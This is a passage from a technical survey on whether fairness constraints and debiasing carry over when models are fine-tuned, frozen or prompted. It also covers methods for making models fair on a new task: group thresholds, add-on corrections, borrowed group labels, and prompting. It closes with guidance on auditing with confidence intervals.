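Freezing reduced the disparity in one of the three cases and increased it in the other two, and it always lowered performance on the target task. On the tweets, it nearly doubled the false positives. Jin and colleagues suggest that a frozen encoder gives the new head too little to work with, so the head relies on simple but misleading associations. The table has no frozen encoder trained without debiasing for comparison, so it shows that freezing is a poor way to use these encoders, but not how much of their fairness a new head retains.

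Their explanation for why debiasing survives fine-tuning at all concerns the gradient of the word importance $\phi$. If $\eta$ is the size of a training step and $L_T$ is the target loss, one step changes the importance of a group name by approximately:

$$|\Delta\phi|\approx\eta\,\big|\nabla\phi\cdot\nabla L_T\big|\le\eta\,\lVert\nabla\phi\rVert\,\lVert\nabla L_T\rVert$$

A small gradient $\nabla\phi$ therefore means the importance changes slowly, whatever the new task is. In the debiased models, both the importance of group names and its gradient started small and stayed small throughout fine-tuning on the target data.

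This also suggests when debiasing should fail. At the end of the first stage, the gradients of the prediction loss and the penalty cancel out. The weights suit both objectives if both gradients are small. But if both are large, the penalty is keeping the prediction loss from changing the weights, which will start to change once the penalty is removed. Jin and colleagues measured the gradients but didn't vary them independently of the debiasing, so the small gradients could be a by-product of whatever makes the effect last.

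### The bias transfer hypothesis

Two years later, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) reached a much less hopeful conclusion in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*. They named and tested the *bias transfer hypothesis*, that social biases a language model acquires in pre-training persist through fine-tuning and cause harm on specific tasks. If this is true, reducing bias before fine-tuning should reduce it afterwards.

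They also used RoBERTa on two classification tasks. The first was to predict which of 28 occupations a person had, using more than 400,000 biographies with the pronouns removed. They measured bias as the ratio between the true positive rates for women's and men's biographies in each occupation, with gender taken from the original pronouns. The second task was to detect toxic comments among about 130,000 from Wikipedia discussion pages. There, they measured bias as the tendency to flag harmless comments that mention any of 50 identity terms.

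None of their interventions before fine-tuning was a fairness constraint in training. They added random noise to the model's word representations, replaced the pre-trained weights with random ones, or applied SentDebias. SentDebias finds directions $v_j$ that represent gender and subtracts them from each representation $h$:

$$\hat h=h-\gamma\sum_j\langle h,v_j\rangle v_j$$

The team raised $\gamma$ from the standard setting of 1 to as high as 50, which reduced the association between pronouns and occupations in the pre-trained model. After fine-tuning, however, the biases for the 28 occupations had a correlation of 0.96 with those of an untreated model. The classifier still recognised male surgeons 1.3 times as often as female ones.

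Skipping pre-training is the most drastic test, because it removes every bias the model could have inherited from that stage. Accuracy on the biographies fell from 86.3% to 80.4%, but the pattern of bias across occupations stayed almost the same, with a correlation of 0.93. Debiasing the pre-trained model therefore could not have achieved much on that task. On the Wikipedia comments, the correlation was 0.64 and the median bias fell modestly, but the largest biases, such as the one against the word "gay", did not shrink.

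Steed and colleagues then used regression to find what predicted the final bias. On the biographies, the pre-trained model's bias alone explained 3% of the variation. Adding the share of women in each occupation in the fine-tuning data raised this to 50%. On the comments, adding the share of toxic comments among those that mention each term raised the figure from 7% to 29%. Steed and colleagues say that the fine-tuning data explain most of the variation, which is too strong, because at least half remains unexplained in both tasks. But the fine-tuning data predicted the final bias much better than the pre-trained model's bias did.

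Changing those data had surprisingly little effect. Balancing the number of men and women within each occupation left the biases almost unchanged. Deleting every comment that mentioned an identity term removed the pattern of bias only in models without pre-training. A pre-trained model still classified the word "gay" on its own as toxic, presumably because of how people use it online. The paper therefore reports a case of inherited bias, even though it found little benefit from debiasing before fine-tuning.

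Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, repeated most of this design with BERT and got mostly matching results, but they had more success reducing bias by changing the data. They deleted from the biographies the 75 words whose BERT representations were closest to "he" or "she". This reduced the bias for every occupation in the pre-trained model, whereas balancing the numbers of men and women again did nothing. The classifier had presumably been using the deleted words to infer each person's gender.

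### Biases that survive fine-tuning and prompting

In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) planted or amplified a bias in the source data of image models and checked whether it was still there after transfer. They did not test any way of removing a bias during source training.

Their most relevant experiment used CelebA photographs, with age as the label. The source data contained 4,000 old men and 1,000 old women, but 1,000 young men and 4,000 young women, so the model learned to associate men with old age. The team then adapted the model to a dataset of only women, half old and half young. The adapted model was still more likely to classify a man as old, both with a frozen encoder and with full fine-tuning. With a frozen encoder, the bias also remained when the target dataset had equal numbers of old and young men and women.

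For a more controlled comparison, Salman and colleagues introduced an artificial bias. They put a small yellow square on some of the dog pictures in ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and transferred a model trained on it to other image datasets. Adding the square to a picture then changed the transferred models' predictions, though less after full fine-tuning than with a frozen encoder. When the target data contained squares spread evenly across all the labels, full fine-tuning removed the bias, but training a new head on a frozen encoder did not remove it completely. This fits the earlier finding that freezing the encoder does not protect against bias, since a frozen encoder can preserve bias just as well as fairness.

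Prompting doesn't change a model's weights, so even more bias should persist. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3, Falcon and Mistral models on sentences in which a pronoun could refer to one of two occupations. For each of 40 occupations, they measured how much more often the model chose that occupation when the pronoun was male than when it was female. They did this once using the probabilities the model gave to each possible answer, and again using multiple-choice prompts, with or without worked examples. The two sets of biases had a correlation of at least 0.94 in every model.

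A correlation measures whether the same occupations are biased in the same direction, so it can stay high while the biases shrink. In Llama 3 70B, prompting without examples reduced the average bias from 22.0% to 9.9%. Changing the number and content of the worked examples also sometimes lowered the average bias in Llama 3 8B, but the correlation never fell below 0.90. The correlation was weaker for some other attributes in question answering, such as nationality (at least 0.42) and sexual orientation (at least 0.47). The prompt-based remedies the team tried worked on some models but not others.

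Sivakumar and colleagues present their results as challenging the view that bias does not transfer, and name Steed and colleagues among its sources. They suggest that the type of model, the method of adaptation and the use of different bias measures before and after adaptation could explain the conflict. The two groups also asked different questions. Steed and colleagues also found a correlation, of 0.43 on the biographies and 0.59 on the comments, but changing the pre-trained model had little effect on the final bias. Sivakumar and colleagues did not change the model, and they say that they make no causal claim.

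| Study | Change to the source model | Reuse | In-processing constraint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Word penalty or adversary | Fine-tuning, some frozen encoders | Yes |
| Steed and colleagues | SentDebias, noise or no pre-training | Fine-tuning | No |
| Baksi and colleagues | Noise or no pre-training | Fine-tuning | No |
| Salman and colleagues | Bias added to the source data | Fine-tuning and frozen encoders | No |
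| Sivakumar and colleagues | None | Prompting | No |

### How bias can persist while its mitigation fades

It may seem contradictory that fine-tuning leaves a bias in place but wipes out the attempt to remove it. Salman and colleagues give a simple linear example that helps to resolve this. When a linear classifier with weights $w$ trains on a case $x_i$ with label $y_i$, the gradient is:

$$\nabla_w L=\big(\sigma(w^\top x_i)-y_i\big)\,x_i$$

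Here $\sigma$ turns the score into a probability. Every update is a multiple of some $x_i$, so training can't change the weights in any direction that the target data don't contain. A model that has learned to associate men with age will keep that association if the target data include no men.

The same argument applies to a debiased model. In the lending example, an accurate model gave home ownership a weight of 0.3, and the demographic parity penalty reduced it to 0. Suppose a lender fine-tunes either model on new applicants with half the squared error as the loss, after centring the features so that each has a mean of zero. If home ownership is unrelated to the other features, its weight after $t$ steps of size $\eta$ is:

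$$w_t=w^*+(1-\eta s)^t\,(w_0-w^*)$$

$w_0$ is the starting weight, $w^*$ is the most accurate weight for the target data, and $s$ is the variance of home ownership among the new applicants.

| Target data | Biased start, $w_0=0.3$ | Debiased start, $w_0=0$ |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody owns a home, $s=0$ | Stays at 0.3 | Stays at 0 |
| Ownership predicts the label, $w^*=0.3$ | Stays at 0.3 | Rises to 0.3 |
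| Ownership is useless, $w^*=0$ | Falls to 0 | Stays at 0 |

In the middle row, the bias persists and the mitigation fades, because the biased weight is also the accurate one. Real target data, such as the biographies, often resemble this row, since the same social patterns appear in the pre-training and fine-tuning data. Zhang and Zhou's refitted heads also fit this row, since they regained most of their original gap once the penalty was gone. The dataset of women's faces is closer to the top row, and the evenly spread yellow squares are closer to the bottom one.

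The mitigation fades more with more training. If half of the new applicants own a home, $s$ is 0.25. With a step size of 0.1, the debiased weight rises to 0.22 after 50 steps and to 0.28 after 100. This may partly explain why Jin and colleagues found more carry-over than Steed and colleagues. Stormfront has about 7,900 training sentences and Gab about 23,000, whereas Steed and colleagues fine-tuned on roughly 320,000 biographies. The type of debiasing also differed, so an experiment that varies only the amount of data would be needed to show whether it explains the whole difference.

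The linear example doesn't account for the frozen encoder that stayed biased on a balanced set of faces, since the bottom row predicts that the bias would disappear. The encoder probably stayed biased because it had mixed the signs of age with the signs of sex. A new head can only reweight what the encoder supplies, so it may be unable to use one without the other.

### Current language models and small added weights

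Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, measured bias in more than 780 saved versions of language models. They tested which sentence each model assigned a higher probability in pairs that differ only in whether they fit a stereotype. In a one-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, the preference for stereotypes grew most during the first 7% of pre-training, at about the same time as general language ability. It then stayed fairly stable through all later stages, including instruction tuning and reinforcement learning.

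They also copied internal activations between each pre-trained model and its post-trained version. After they disrupted a model's processing of the group named in a sentence, activations from the other version restored the stereotyped preference about as well as the model's own. This worked in both directions for OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Post-training therefore left the internal representation of the bias largely intact, but slightly changed the strength of the preference. For stereotypes about professions, the preference rose by 14% in OLMo 2 and fell by 9% in Llama 3.2.

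Yahia and colleagues examined standard post-training, not a penalty or any other method aimed at these biases, so their evidence doesn't establish their conclusion that effective debiasing has to happen during pre-training. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) shows that targeted fine-tuning can make a difference. The fine-tuning applied LoRA, the small added matrices that FairNet also uses, to a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. The training data paired each prompt with many different valid answers to stop the model from favouring one of them. This encourages variety but doesn't constrain the gap between groups.

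The improvement carried over to kinds of prompt that were not in the training data. "Deep" biases, which persist when the question is reworded, fell from 10.8% to 6.3% of prompt families. "Shallow" biases, which disappear when the question is reworded, fell from 25.0% to 14.7%. Both fell by about 41% relative to their starting rates, although the paper emphasises the larger absolute drop in shallow biases.

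Added weights can also move from one model to another. In *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025), researchers trained debiasing weights on the base versions of Llama and Mistral and loaded them into the instruction-tuned versions. The weights still reduced bias strongly, with only a slight loss of language ability. The researchers predict that models fine-tuned from an unbiased base model will also be essentially unbiased. Loading the weights after instruction tuning is an easier test, because no later training can undo them. When Jin and colleagues fine-tuned after debiasing, much of the benefit disappeared.

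A *task vector* is the same idea applied to all of a model's weights. It is the difference $\Delta\theta=\theta_{task}-\theta_{base}$ between a fine-tuned model and its base, and developers can scale it and add it to a model without further training. Gomezjurado Gonzalez, Naganuma and colleagues (2025), in *On Fairness of Task Arithmetic*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B separately on hate speech data about each demographic group and merged the results:

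$$\theta=\theta_{base}+\lambda\sum_g\Delta\theta_g$$

Merging improved fairness over ordinary fine-tuning on all the data for five of seven gender groups but only three of eight racial groups. The demographic parity and equalized odds gaps, averaged over the gender groups, were mostly smaller than with full fine-tuning or LoRA once $\lambda$ exceeded about 0.3, and accuracy stayed competitive. Adding one more group's vector to a fine-tuned model had unpredictable effects. The vector for men reduced the average gaps between gender groups, but the one for Native Americans increased the gaps between racial groups.

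The paper also derives an upper bound on the demographic parity gap. The bound grows as each group's coefficient moves away from 1. The proof assumes that the equally weighted model has no gap and that the coefficients add up to the number of groups. Under the second assumption, a coefficient shared by all groups must equal 1, so the bound doesn't strictly cover the smaller shared values in the experiments. The experiments show that merging weights can change fairness on the task the weights were trained on. None of them involved a fairness constraint or a new task, so they don't show whether a fair model's task vector would make another model fair.

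*Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) examines later decisions, but uses unlearning instead of a fairness penalty. Reducing gender stereotypes in a language model was associated with smaller differences between groups in many of the settings tested, but the effect depended on the model. A larger reduction in stereotypes did not reliably lead to fairer decisions, and adding a remedy on the task itself often improved fairness further.

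## Getting a fair model on a new task

Developers can't rely on an earlier fairness constraint to carry over, so they usually have to make the model fair on the target task itself. The methods for doing this differ in which group labels they need and how much of the model developers must be able to change.

| Option | Group labels needed | Access needed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty during fine-tuning | Target training data | Model weights | Many training runs |
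| Group thresholds | Target validation data, and every person at prediction time | Scores | Very little |
| Add-on correction | Some target data | Scores | Training a small model |
| Joint training with a related task | Related task, and target validation data | Model weights and both datasets | Training on both tasks |
| Borrowed group predictor | Another dataset | Representations | Training a few small networks |
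| Prompts and chosen examples | Target validation data, and sometimes every person | Text prompts | Many trial predictions |

### Applying the constraint again

The most direct option is to keep the fairness penalty in the loss while fine-tuning on the target data. When Zhang and Zhou did this on UCI Adult, it mostly reduced the gap that the penalty targeted. Aguirre and Dredze (2024), in *Transferring Fairness using Multi-Task Learning with Limited Demographic Information*, provide evidence from six text classification tasks. They take people with the same true label, find the two groups whose chances of getting a particular prediction differ most, and report the logarithm of the ratio:

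$$\varepsilon=\max_{\hat y,\,y,\,i,\,j}\;\ln\frac{P(\hat y\mid G=i,\,Y=y)}{P(\hat y\mid G=j,\,Y=y)}$$

A value of 0 is perfectly fair, and 0.28 means one group's chance is 1.32 times another's. Penalizing this quantity lowered it on five of the six tasks, for example from 0.95 to 0.77 when predicting whether a product review was positive. The F1 score never fell by more than 0.7 points.

On HateXplain, the collection of hate speech posts, the penalty failed to lower $\varepsilon$, which rose slightly from 1.58 to 1.63. The test set has 681 posts about five racial groups, and only about 35 of them concern Hispanic people. If four in five of those are toxic, as in the test set overall, only about seven are harmless. A single changed prediction can then move $\varepsilon$ a lot, so the result is weak evidence about whether the penalty helped.

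A penalty also takes a lot of tuning. Aguirre and Dredze searched 9 combinations of settings for each ordinary model and 162 for each penalised one. A developer who lacks group labels for the target training data, or who can't change the model's weights, needs another option.

### A threshold for each group

Hardt and colleagues proposed choosing a separate threshold for each group after training. In the applicant example, the model selects 32 of the 40 qualified people in group A but only 24 of the 40 in group B. The employer can lower group B's threshold until the model selects 32 qualified people from that group too. This closes the equality of opportunity gap, but the model also selects more unqualified people from group B.

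Equalized odds is harder because two rates have to match at once, and one threshold per group usually can't do that. Hardt and colleagues solve this with some random decisions. Suppose the employer has only the model's yes-or-no answers and wants group A to have group B's rates, 0.60 among the qualified and 0.43 among the unqualified. It can follow the model for a random third of group A, accept another third and reject the rest:

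$$\frac{0.80+1+0}{3}=0.60\qquad\frac{0.30+1+0}{3}=0.43$$

The groups now have equal rates, but overall accuracy has fallen from 66% to 58%, which is lower than the 60% the employer would get by rejecting everyone. The employer has better options if it can see the scores, though making the rates exactly equal can still require random decisions.

Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, allow a gap of up to $r$ in each rate and use linear programming to find the most accurate thresholds within that limit. In one of their examples, a limit of 0.05 removed the need for random decisions.

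Cruz and Hardt also argue that earlier comparisons put thresholds at a disadvantage. Researchers had compared thresholds that removed the gap between groups entirely with methods that left some gap, and had started from different underlying models. Cruz and Hardt correct for the second problem by *unprocessing*, which means taking a model trained for fairness and choosing the group thresholds that make it most accurate, ignoring fairness. This shows how good the model's scores are, and other thresholds can then be applied to those scores to produce any chosen gap.

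Cruz and Hardt compared about 11,000 models on six tabular datasets, using 20 combinations of model and fairness method. On each of the five census datasets, they took the model with the most accurate unprocessed scores and varied its group thresholds. The results matched or beat the accuracy of every other model at every size of gap between groups, within 95% confidence intervals. One of the best competitors, the reductions approach, took about ten times as long to train as an ordinary model.

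However, on three of the five census datasets, a model trained with a fairness method produced the most accurate scores. A developer can include such models among the candidates and still use thresholds for the final adjustment.

The result holds for equalized odds on tabular data, where ordinary models probably come close to the best possible scores. The validation set for each census task also had over 100,000 people, enough to estimate the thresholds precisely. On a new task with 50 qualified people in a group, the chosen threshold could easily be wrong. Thresholds fitted on the source population also need to be refitted on the target population.

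In *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how fairness methods affect accuracy. They averaged the gaps between men and women in true and false positive rates over four types of model. On COMPAS, equalizing error rates after training reduced the average gap from 0.259 to 0.028 and accuracy from 64.6% to 60.9%. On Adult, it reduced the gap from 0.086 to 0.026 and accuracy from 84.9% to 82.6%. A different method, which changes only decisions near the threshold, kept accuracy on COMPAS at 64.7% with a gap of 0.046, but it widened the gap on Adult to 0.118.

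Group thresholds also require every applicant's group label, which some organisations can't collect and others can't lawfully use in the decision.

### A correction added to the model's output

FRAPPÉ avoids asking for the group label at prediction time. Țifrea, Lahoti and colleagues (2023), in *FRAPPÉ*, keep the original model $f$ fixed and train a small model $T$ whose output they add to its score:

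$$\min_T\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_i D\big(f(x_i)+T(x_i),\,f(x_i)\big)+\lambda R(f+T)$$

$D$ measures how far the corrected prediction moves from the original one, and $R$ can be any fairness penalty. For a classifier, the correction is added to the log-odds. If the original model gives an applicant a 40% chance of repaying, a correction of +0.5 raises it to 52%.

The first term needs no true labels or group labels, so the developer can compute it on all available data. Only the fairness penalty needs data from people whose group is known. For logistic regression and similar models, Țifrea and colleagues prove that this objective has the same solution as training with the penalty from the start (in-processing). They have no such proof for neural networks, but on the datasets they tried, a linear correction gave about the same balance of accuracy and fairness as in-processing.

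FRAPPÉ was also much faster than in-processing because it reuses one original model for every penalty weight. Producing a full range of trade-offs with MinDiff on UCI Adult took 11.7 minutes with FRAPPÉ, including the time to train the original model, and 85.4 minutes with in-processing.

FRAPPÉ's advantage over in-processing grew when few people had group labels. In-processing then overfitted the fairness penalty, and stopping training early to prevent this made its predictions worse. In-processing did only slightly better than a crude method that replaces a random share of predictions with the favourable outcome. FRAPPÉ reached a similarly small fairness gap while keeping its predictions accurate.

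The correction can depend on group membership even though it doesn't need the group label. On the Adult dataset, its size was related to gender and, among people of the same gender, to marital status and family relationship. If these features relate to gender differently in a new population, the correction may help the wrong people. Țifrea and colleagues assume that the data with group labels come from the same population as the rest, and leave the effect of a difference between the two populations to future work.

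### Borrowing group labels from a related task

A developer may have no group labels for the target training data but plenty for another dataset. Aguirre and Dredze train one encoder on both tasks at once, with a separate head for each. The loss contains the prediction loss for both tasks and a fairness penalty for the one with group labels:

$$L_{target}+L_{related}+\lambda\,\varepsilon_{related}$$

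The penalty and the target task change the shared encoder at the same time. The table shows $\varepsilon$ on the target task (lower is better).

| Target task | Ordinary training | Penalty, target's own group labels | Joint training, no penalty | Joint training, borrowed group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Medical conditions | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
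| Hate speech | 1.58 | 1.63 | 1.45 | 0.80 |
| Sentiment of tweets | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Sentiment of reviews | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| Topic of reviews | 1.42 | 1.04 | 1.52 | 0.86 |

Borrowed labels did better than the target task's own labels on five tasks and equally well on the sixth. This surprising result is consistent in direction, but the small test groups are a reason for caution. Most of the improvement came from the penalty, since joint training without it made two tasks less fair. The exception was predicting death in hospital, where joint training did slightly better without the penalty.

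The model has to train on both tasks together. When Aguirre and Dredze trained on the related task first and then fine-tuned for hate speech without a penalty, $\varepsilon$ was 1.42, and only about a fifth of the improvement from joint training remained. Freezing the encoder after the first stage lowered $\varepsilon$ to 0.60, but the F1 score fell from 71.3 to 63.4. Joint training needs the source data, so it isn't an option for someone who receives only the finished model.

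The related task didn't have to be similar to the new one. For tweet sentiment, borrowing from product reviews gave 0.23 and borrowing from hospital deaths gave 0.25, compared with 0.28 from hate speech posts on social media. Borrowing from the medical conditions task gave 0.32, hardly better than ordinary training, perhaps because the joint model predicted those conditions poorly. Most of these pairings lack a version without the penalty, so joint training itself may explain part of the gain.

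A bigger limitation is that the team chose the fairest settings using group labels from the target's validation data, which a developer in this position may not have. When the team instead chose settings by fairness on the related task, the models for two of the four target tasks were less fair than with ordinary training. For review sentiment, $\varepsilon$ was 0.89, compared with 0.83 for ordinary training. Borrowing from a related task can replace the target's group labels in training, but the developer still needs some of those labels to choose a model.

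### Reusing a group predictor

*Fair Text Classification via Transferable Representations* (Leteno, Perrot and colleagues, 2025) trains a small network to predict group membership on any dataset that has group labels, then freezes it and uses it while training the target classifier. The ability to recognise the group carries over to the target task, and the fairness penalty acts directly on that task.

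The penalty compares the classifier's hidden representation $Z_y$ with the group predictor's, $Z_a$. For each batch of texts, training collects the real pairs and then shuffles them, so that each $Z_y$ sits next to the $Z_a$ of a random text. If the two representations are unrelated, shuffling makes no difference. The penalty is the distance between the two collections:

$$\min\; L+\beta\,W_1\big(p(Z_y,Z_a),\;p(Z_y)\,p(Z_a)\big)$$

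$W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement that turns one distribution into the other, which a further small network estimates.

In the main test, the model read a person's biography and predicted which of 28 occupations they had. The gap is the root mean square, across the occupations, of the difference in true positive rates between men and women, in percentage points.

| Data for the group predictor | Predictor's accuracy | Gap | Accuracy on occupations |
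|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness penalty | – | 14.9 | 82.3% |
| 1% of the biographies | 99.0% | 11.0 | 82.4% |
| 8,640 template sentences | 98.1% | 11.1 | 82.2% |
| 2,700 generated descriptions of people | 98.4% | 11.1 | 82.4% |
| The same descriptions without gendered words | 75.3% | 13.2 | 82.5% |
| The same, with the two datasets aligned | 98.0% | 11.3 | 82.4% |

Group labels from unrelated text worked about as well as labels for the biographies themselves, as long as the predictor recognised gender accurately. Removing words such as "he" and "daughter" from the unrelated text eliminated more than half of the improvement. Leteno and colleagues recovered most of it by also training the predictor to represent both datasets similarly, which requires target texts but not their group labels.

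Gender is an easy case because biographies are full of pronouns. The team could not run the same test for race because they had no other dataset with suitable dialect labels. According to their theory, a group predictor that transfers badly could also make the classifier less fair.

On representations from a newer language model, this approach lowered the gap from 13.9 to 10.0 points, with an accuracy of 85.2%. Developers who have full group labels can reduce the gap further with other methods. Combining balanced training with knowledge of each person's group lowered it to 7.3 points, with an accuracy of 84.4%.

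The corrected classifier is no safer to reuse than the original. A new probe could still recover gender from its representation with 96.5% accuracy, so a head for another label would need its own penalty. A developer who expects many new labels may prefer an encoder trained to preserve the input, such as the versions with a reconstruction loss. Those versions improved results on some distant labels but not all.

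### Prompted language models

Asking a model in its prompt to be fair may not be enough to make it fair. *Inducing Group Fairness in Prompt-Based Language Model Decisions* (Atwood, Scherrer and colleagues, 2024) tested this with Google's PaLM 2 on flagging toxic comments. The model wrongly flagged comments mentioning Muslims 1.89 times as often as those mentioning Christians, and comments mentioning Jewish people 1.48 times as often. Adding three versions of "please be as fair as possible", from general to specific, lowered both ratios only to around 1.4.

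A FRAPPÉ-style add-on correction reduced the differences without a severe loss of accuracy. It needs the probabilities the model assigns to "Yes" and "No", which some commercial services don't provide. A correction trained on the smaller PaLM 2 model also improved fairness on a larger one, though accuracy fell more.

When Atwood and colleagues trained a classifier on PaLM 2's representations, a penalty during training did better than the add-on correction. This seems to contradict what Cruz and Hardt found, but the two comparisons used different corrections as well as different types of data. Cruz and Hardt set thresholds using each person's group label, while Atwood and colleagues used a correction that had no access to those labels.

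More elaborate prompting can work better. Cherepanova, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning*, turned rows of four tabular datasets into text and tried four remedies for differences between men and women:

- A language model rewrote the fairness instruction 100 times, each time seeing how earlier versions had scored.
- A *soft prompt*, 50 artificial words stored as adjustable numbers, was trained with a demographic parity penalty.
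- The prompt included similar people of the same gender as worked examples, with more positive answers among the women.
- The model reviewed its answers for 40 people at a time and changed some of them.

The table gives results for UCI Adult. The parity ratio is the lower selection rate divided by the higher one, so 1 is ideal. The equalized odds ratio works the same way.

| Model and remedy | Accuracy | Parity ratio | Equalized odds ratio |
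|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, none | 83% | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Rewritten instruction | 81% | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Soft prompt | 75% | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Chosen examples | 80% | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet, none | 79% | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Reviewing its answers | 73% | 0.98 | 0.74 |

Chosen examples gave the best compromise for Mistral here, but they require each person's gender at prediction time. They can also worsen other fairness criteria. On census income data, they raised Mistral's parity ratio from 0.86 to 0.99 but lowered its equalized odds ratio from 0.89 to 0.59. Reviewing answers made parity worse on the health coverage task for both models tested with it. The figures are probably somewhat too favorable, because the team chose among prompts using demographic parity measured on the test set.

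A language model may be the wrong choice for tabular data. Li and colleagues compared eight traditional fairness methods with eight ways of choosing prompts and examples for GPT-4o-mini, on six combinations of dataset and group. On average, the traditional methods had 48% smaller demographic parity gaps, 60% smaller equality of opportunity gaps, and 11% higher accuracy. The two approaches differed most for racial groups on COMPAS, where the average parity gap was 0.116 for the traditional methods and 0.389 for the language model.

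Testing GPT-5 and three other stronger models on the Adult dataset didn't change the overall result. Fine-tuning a language model on all the training data helped a lot, but the model was not significantly fairer than traditional methods in any comparison. Newer models may do better. The traditional methods also had the full training set, so a developer with only a few dozen labelled cases could reach a different conclusion.

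### Auditing the result

Whichever option the developer picks, an audit on the target task can follow these steps:

1. Write down the criterion, the groups and the largest acceptable gap before seeing any results.
2. Draw a random sample from the people on whom the model will be used, with true labels and group labels. Keep it away from anyone choosing thresholds, prompts or penalty weights.
3. For each group, record the number of people, the base rate, the selection rate, the true and false positive rates, and the accuracy, at the threshold that will be used.
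4. Run the baselines on the same people.
5. Calculate a confidence interval for each gap and for its difference from each baseline.
6. Repeat the audit when the population, label, threshold, prompt or model changes.

As a first baseline, the developer should train an ordinary model on the target data without a fairness term. On tabular data, the developer should also take the most accurate model available and set a separate decision threshold for each group, allowing the same gap between groups as the chosen method. Even where the law forbids such thresholds, they give an idea of how much accuracy the chosen method loses. Always predicting the more common label gives a floor for accuracy. To claim that an earlier constraint carried over, the developer also needs to compare against an otherwise identical model trained without that constraint.

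The sample should keep the natural mix of groups and labels. Li and colleagues found that earlier studies of language models had used test sets with equal numbers of people in each combination of group and label. The average parity gap was 138% larger on a natural sample of the Adult dataset than on a balanced one. Suppose a model selects 80% of high earners and 10% of everyone else, regardless of sex. If 30% of men and 11% of women are high earners, the model selects 31% of men and 18% of women. In a balanced test set it selects 45% of each, so there is no parity gap.

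The equality of opportunity gap was also 50% larger on the natural sample. Base rates don't explain this difference, because the criterion doesn't depend on them. Part of it may be noise from the small number of high-earning women. Each test set had 512 people, so a natural sample would contain only about 20 of these women, compared with 128 in a balanced one. If a model correctly identified 60% of high earners of each sex, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 0.10 in the natural sample and 0.05 in the balanced one. A larger natural sample would reduce this noise, as would adding people from the rare groups and weighting the results to restore the natural mix.

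### A confidence interval for the gap

Suppose an audit finds 300 qualified people in group A, of whom the model selects 252, and 150 in group B, of whom it selects 111. The true positive rates are 0.84 and 0.74, so the gap is 0.10. Its standard error is:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.84\times0.16}{300}+\frac{0.74\times0.26}{150}}=0.042$$

The 95% confidence interval is $0.10\pm1.96\times0.042$, or roughly 0.02 to 0.18. The model almost certainly favours group A. But if the largest acceptable gap is 0.05, we can't tell from the audit whether the model passes, because the interval includes values on both sides of the limit. A cautious rule is to approve the model only when the whole interval lies within the limit.

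Group B contributes about three quarters of the uncertainty. Finding another 150 qualified people in group B would narrow the interval to plus or minus 0.065, whereas another 300 in group A would only narrow it to 0.076. With the same rates and equally large groups, the numbers needed are approximately:

| Margin of error | Qualified people per group | People per group if 20% are qualified |
|---|---|---|
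| ±0.10 | 130 | 630 |
| ±0.05 | 500 | 2,500 |
| ±0.03 | 1,400 | 7,000 |
| ±0.02 | 3,100 | 15,700 |

Comparing two models on the same people requires a different calculation, because the models tend to make errors on the same people. The developer can use the *bootstrap*, which means drawing people at random from the sample, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the original, and then calculating each model's gap on it. The developer repeats this a few thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the differences between the two gaps as the interval. With many groups, the largest gap will look big by chance alone, so the developer should choose the most important comparisons in advance or use wider intervals.

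### When group labels are missing

The best solution is to collect group labels for a random sample of the target population, for instance through a voluntary survey. A few thousand people may be enough for an audit, even if the training data have no group labels. People who decline to answer may differ from those who agree, so the developer should check whether the model selects decliners and respondents at similar rates.

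A group predictor can fill in missing group labels, but its errors distort the measured gap. Suppose it is right for 90% of people in each group, and its errors are unrelated to the model's decisions. If the two groups are equally large, a true gap of 0.10 will appear as 0.08. If the minority is only 10% of the population, half of the people the predictor places in it will belong to the majority, and the same gap will appear as 0.05. The developer can correct for this using a small sample with known groups. If the errors are related to the decisions, the measured gap could be too large or too small, and this correction won't fix it.

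Some training methods use no group labels. BLIND trains a second network to predict when the classifier will be right and gives those easy cases less weight, on the theory that the classifier relies on shortcuts there. In Aguirre and Dredze's tests, it lowered $\varepsilon$ from 1.58 to 1.15 on hate speech but raised it from 0.95 to 1.16 on review sentiment. A developer without group labels couldn't have told whether $\varepsilon$ had risen or fallen.

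In the European Union, the law also affects which labels a developer can collect. The General Data Protection Regulation gives special protection to data on race, religion, health and sexual orientation, though not to sex or age. The AI Act originally let only providers of high-risk systems use specially protected data to detect and correct bias. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, extends this permission to organisations that deploy such systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. An organisation may use the data only when this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate. It must restrict access, protect the data with measures such as pseudonymisation, record why it needed the data, and delete them once it has corrected the bias. Whether a lender may apply a different threshold to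 each ethnic group is still a question for anti-discrimination law.
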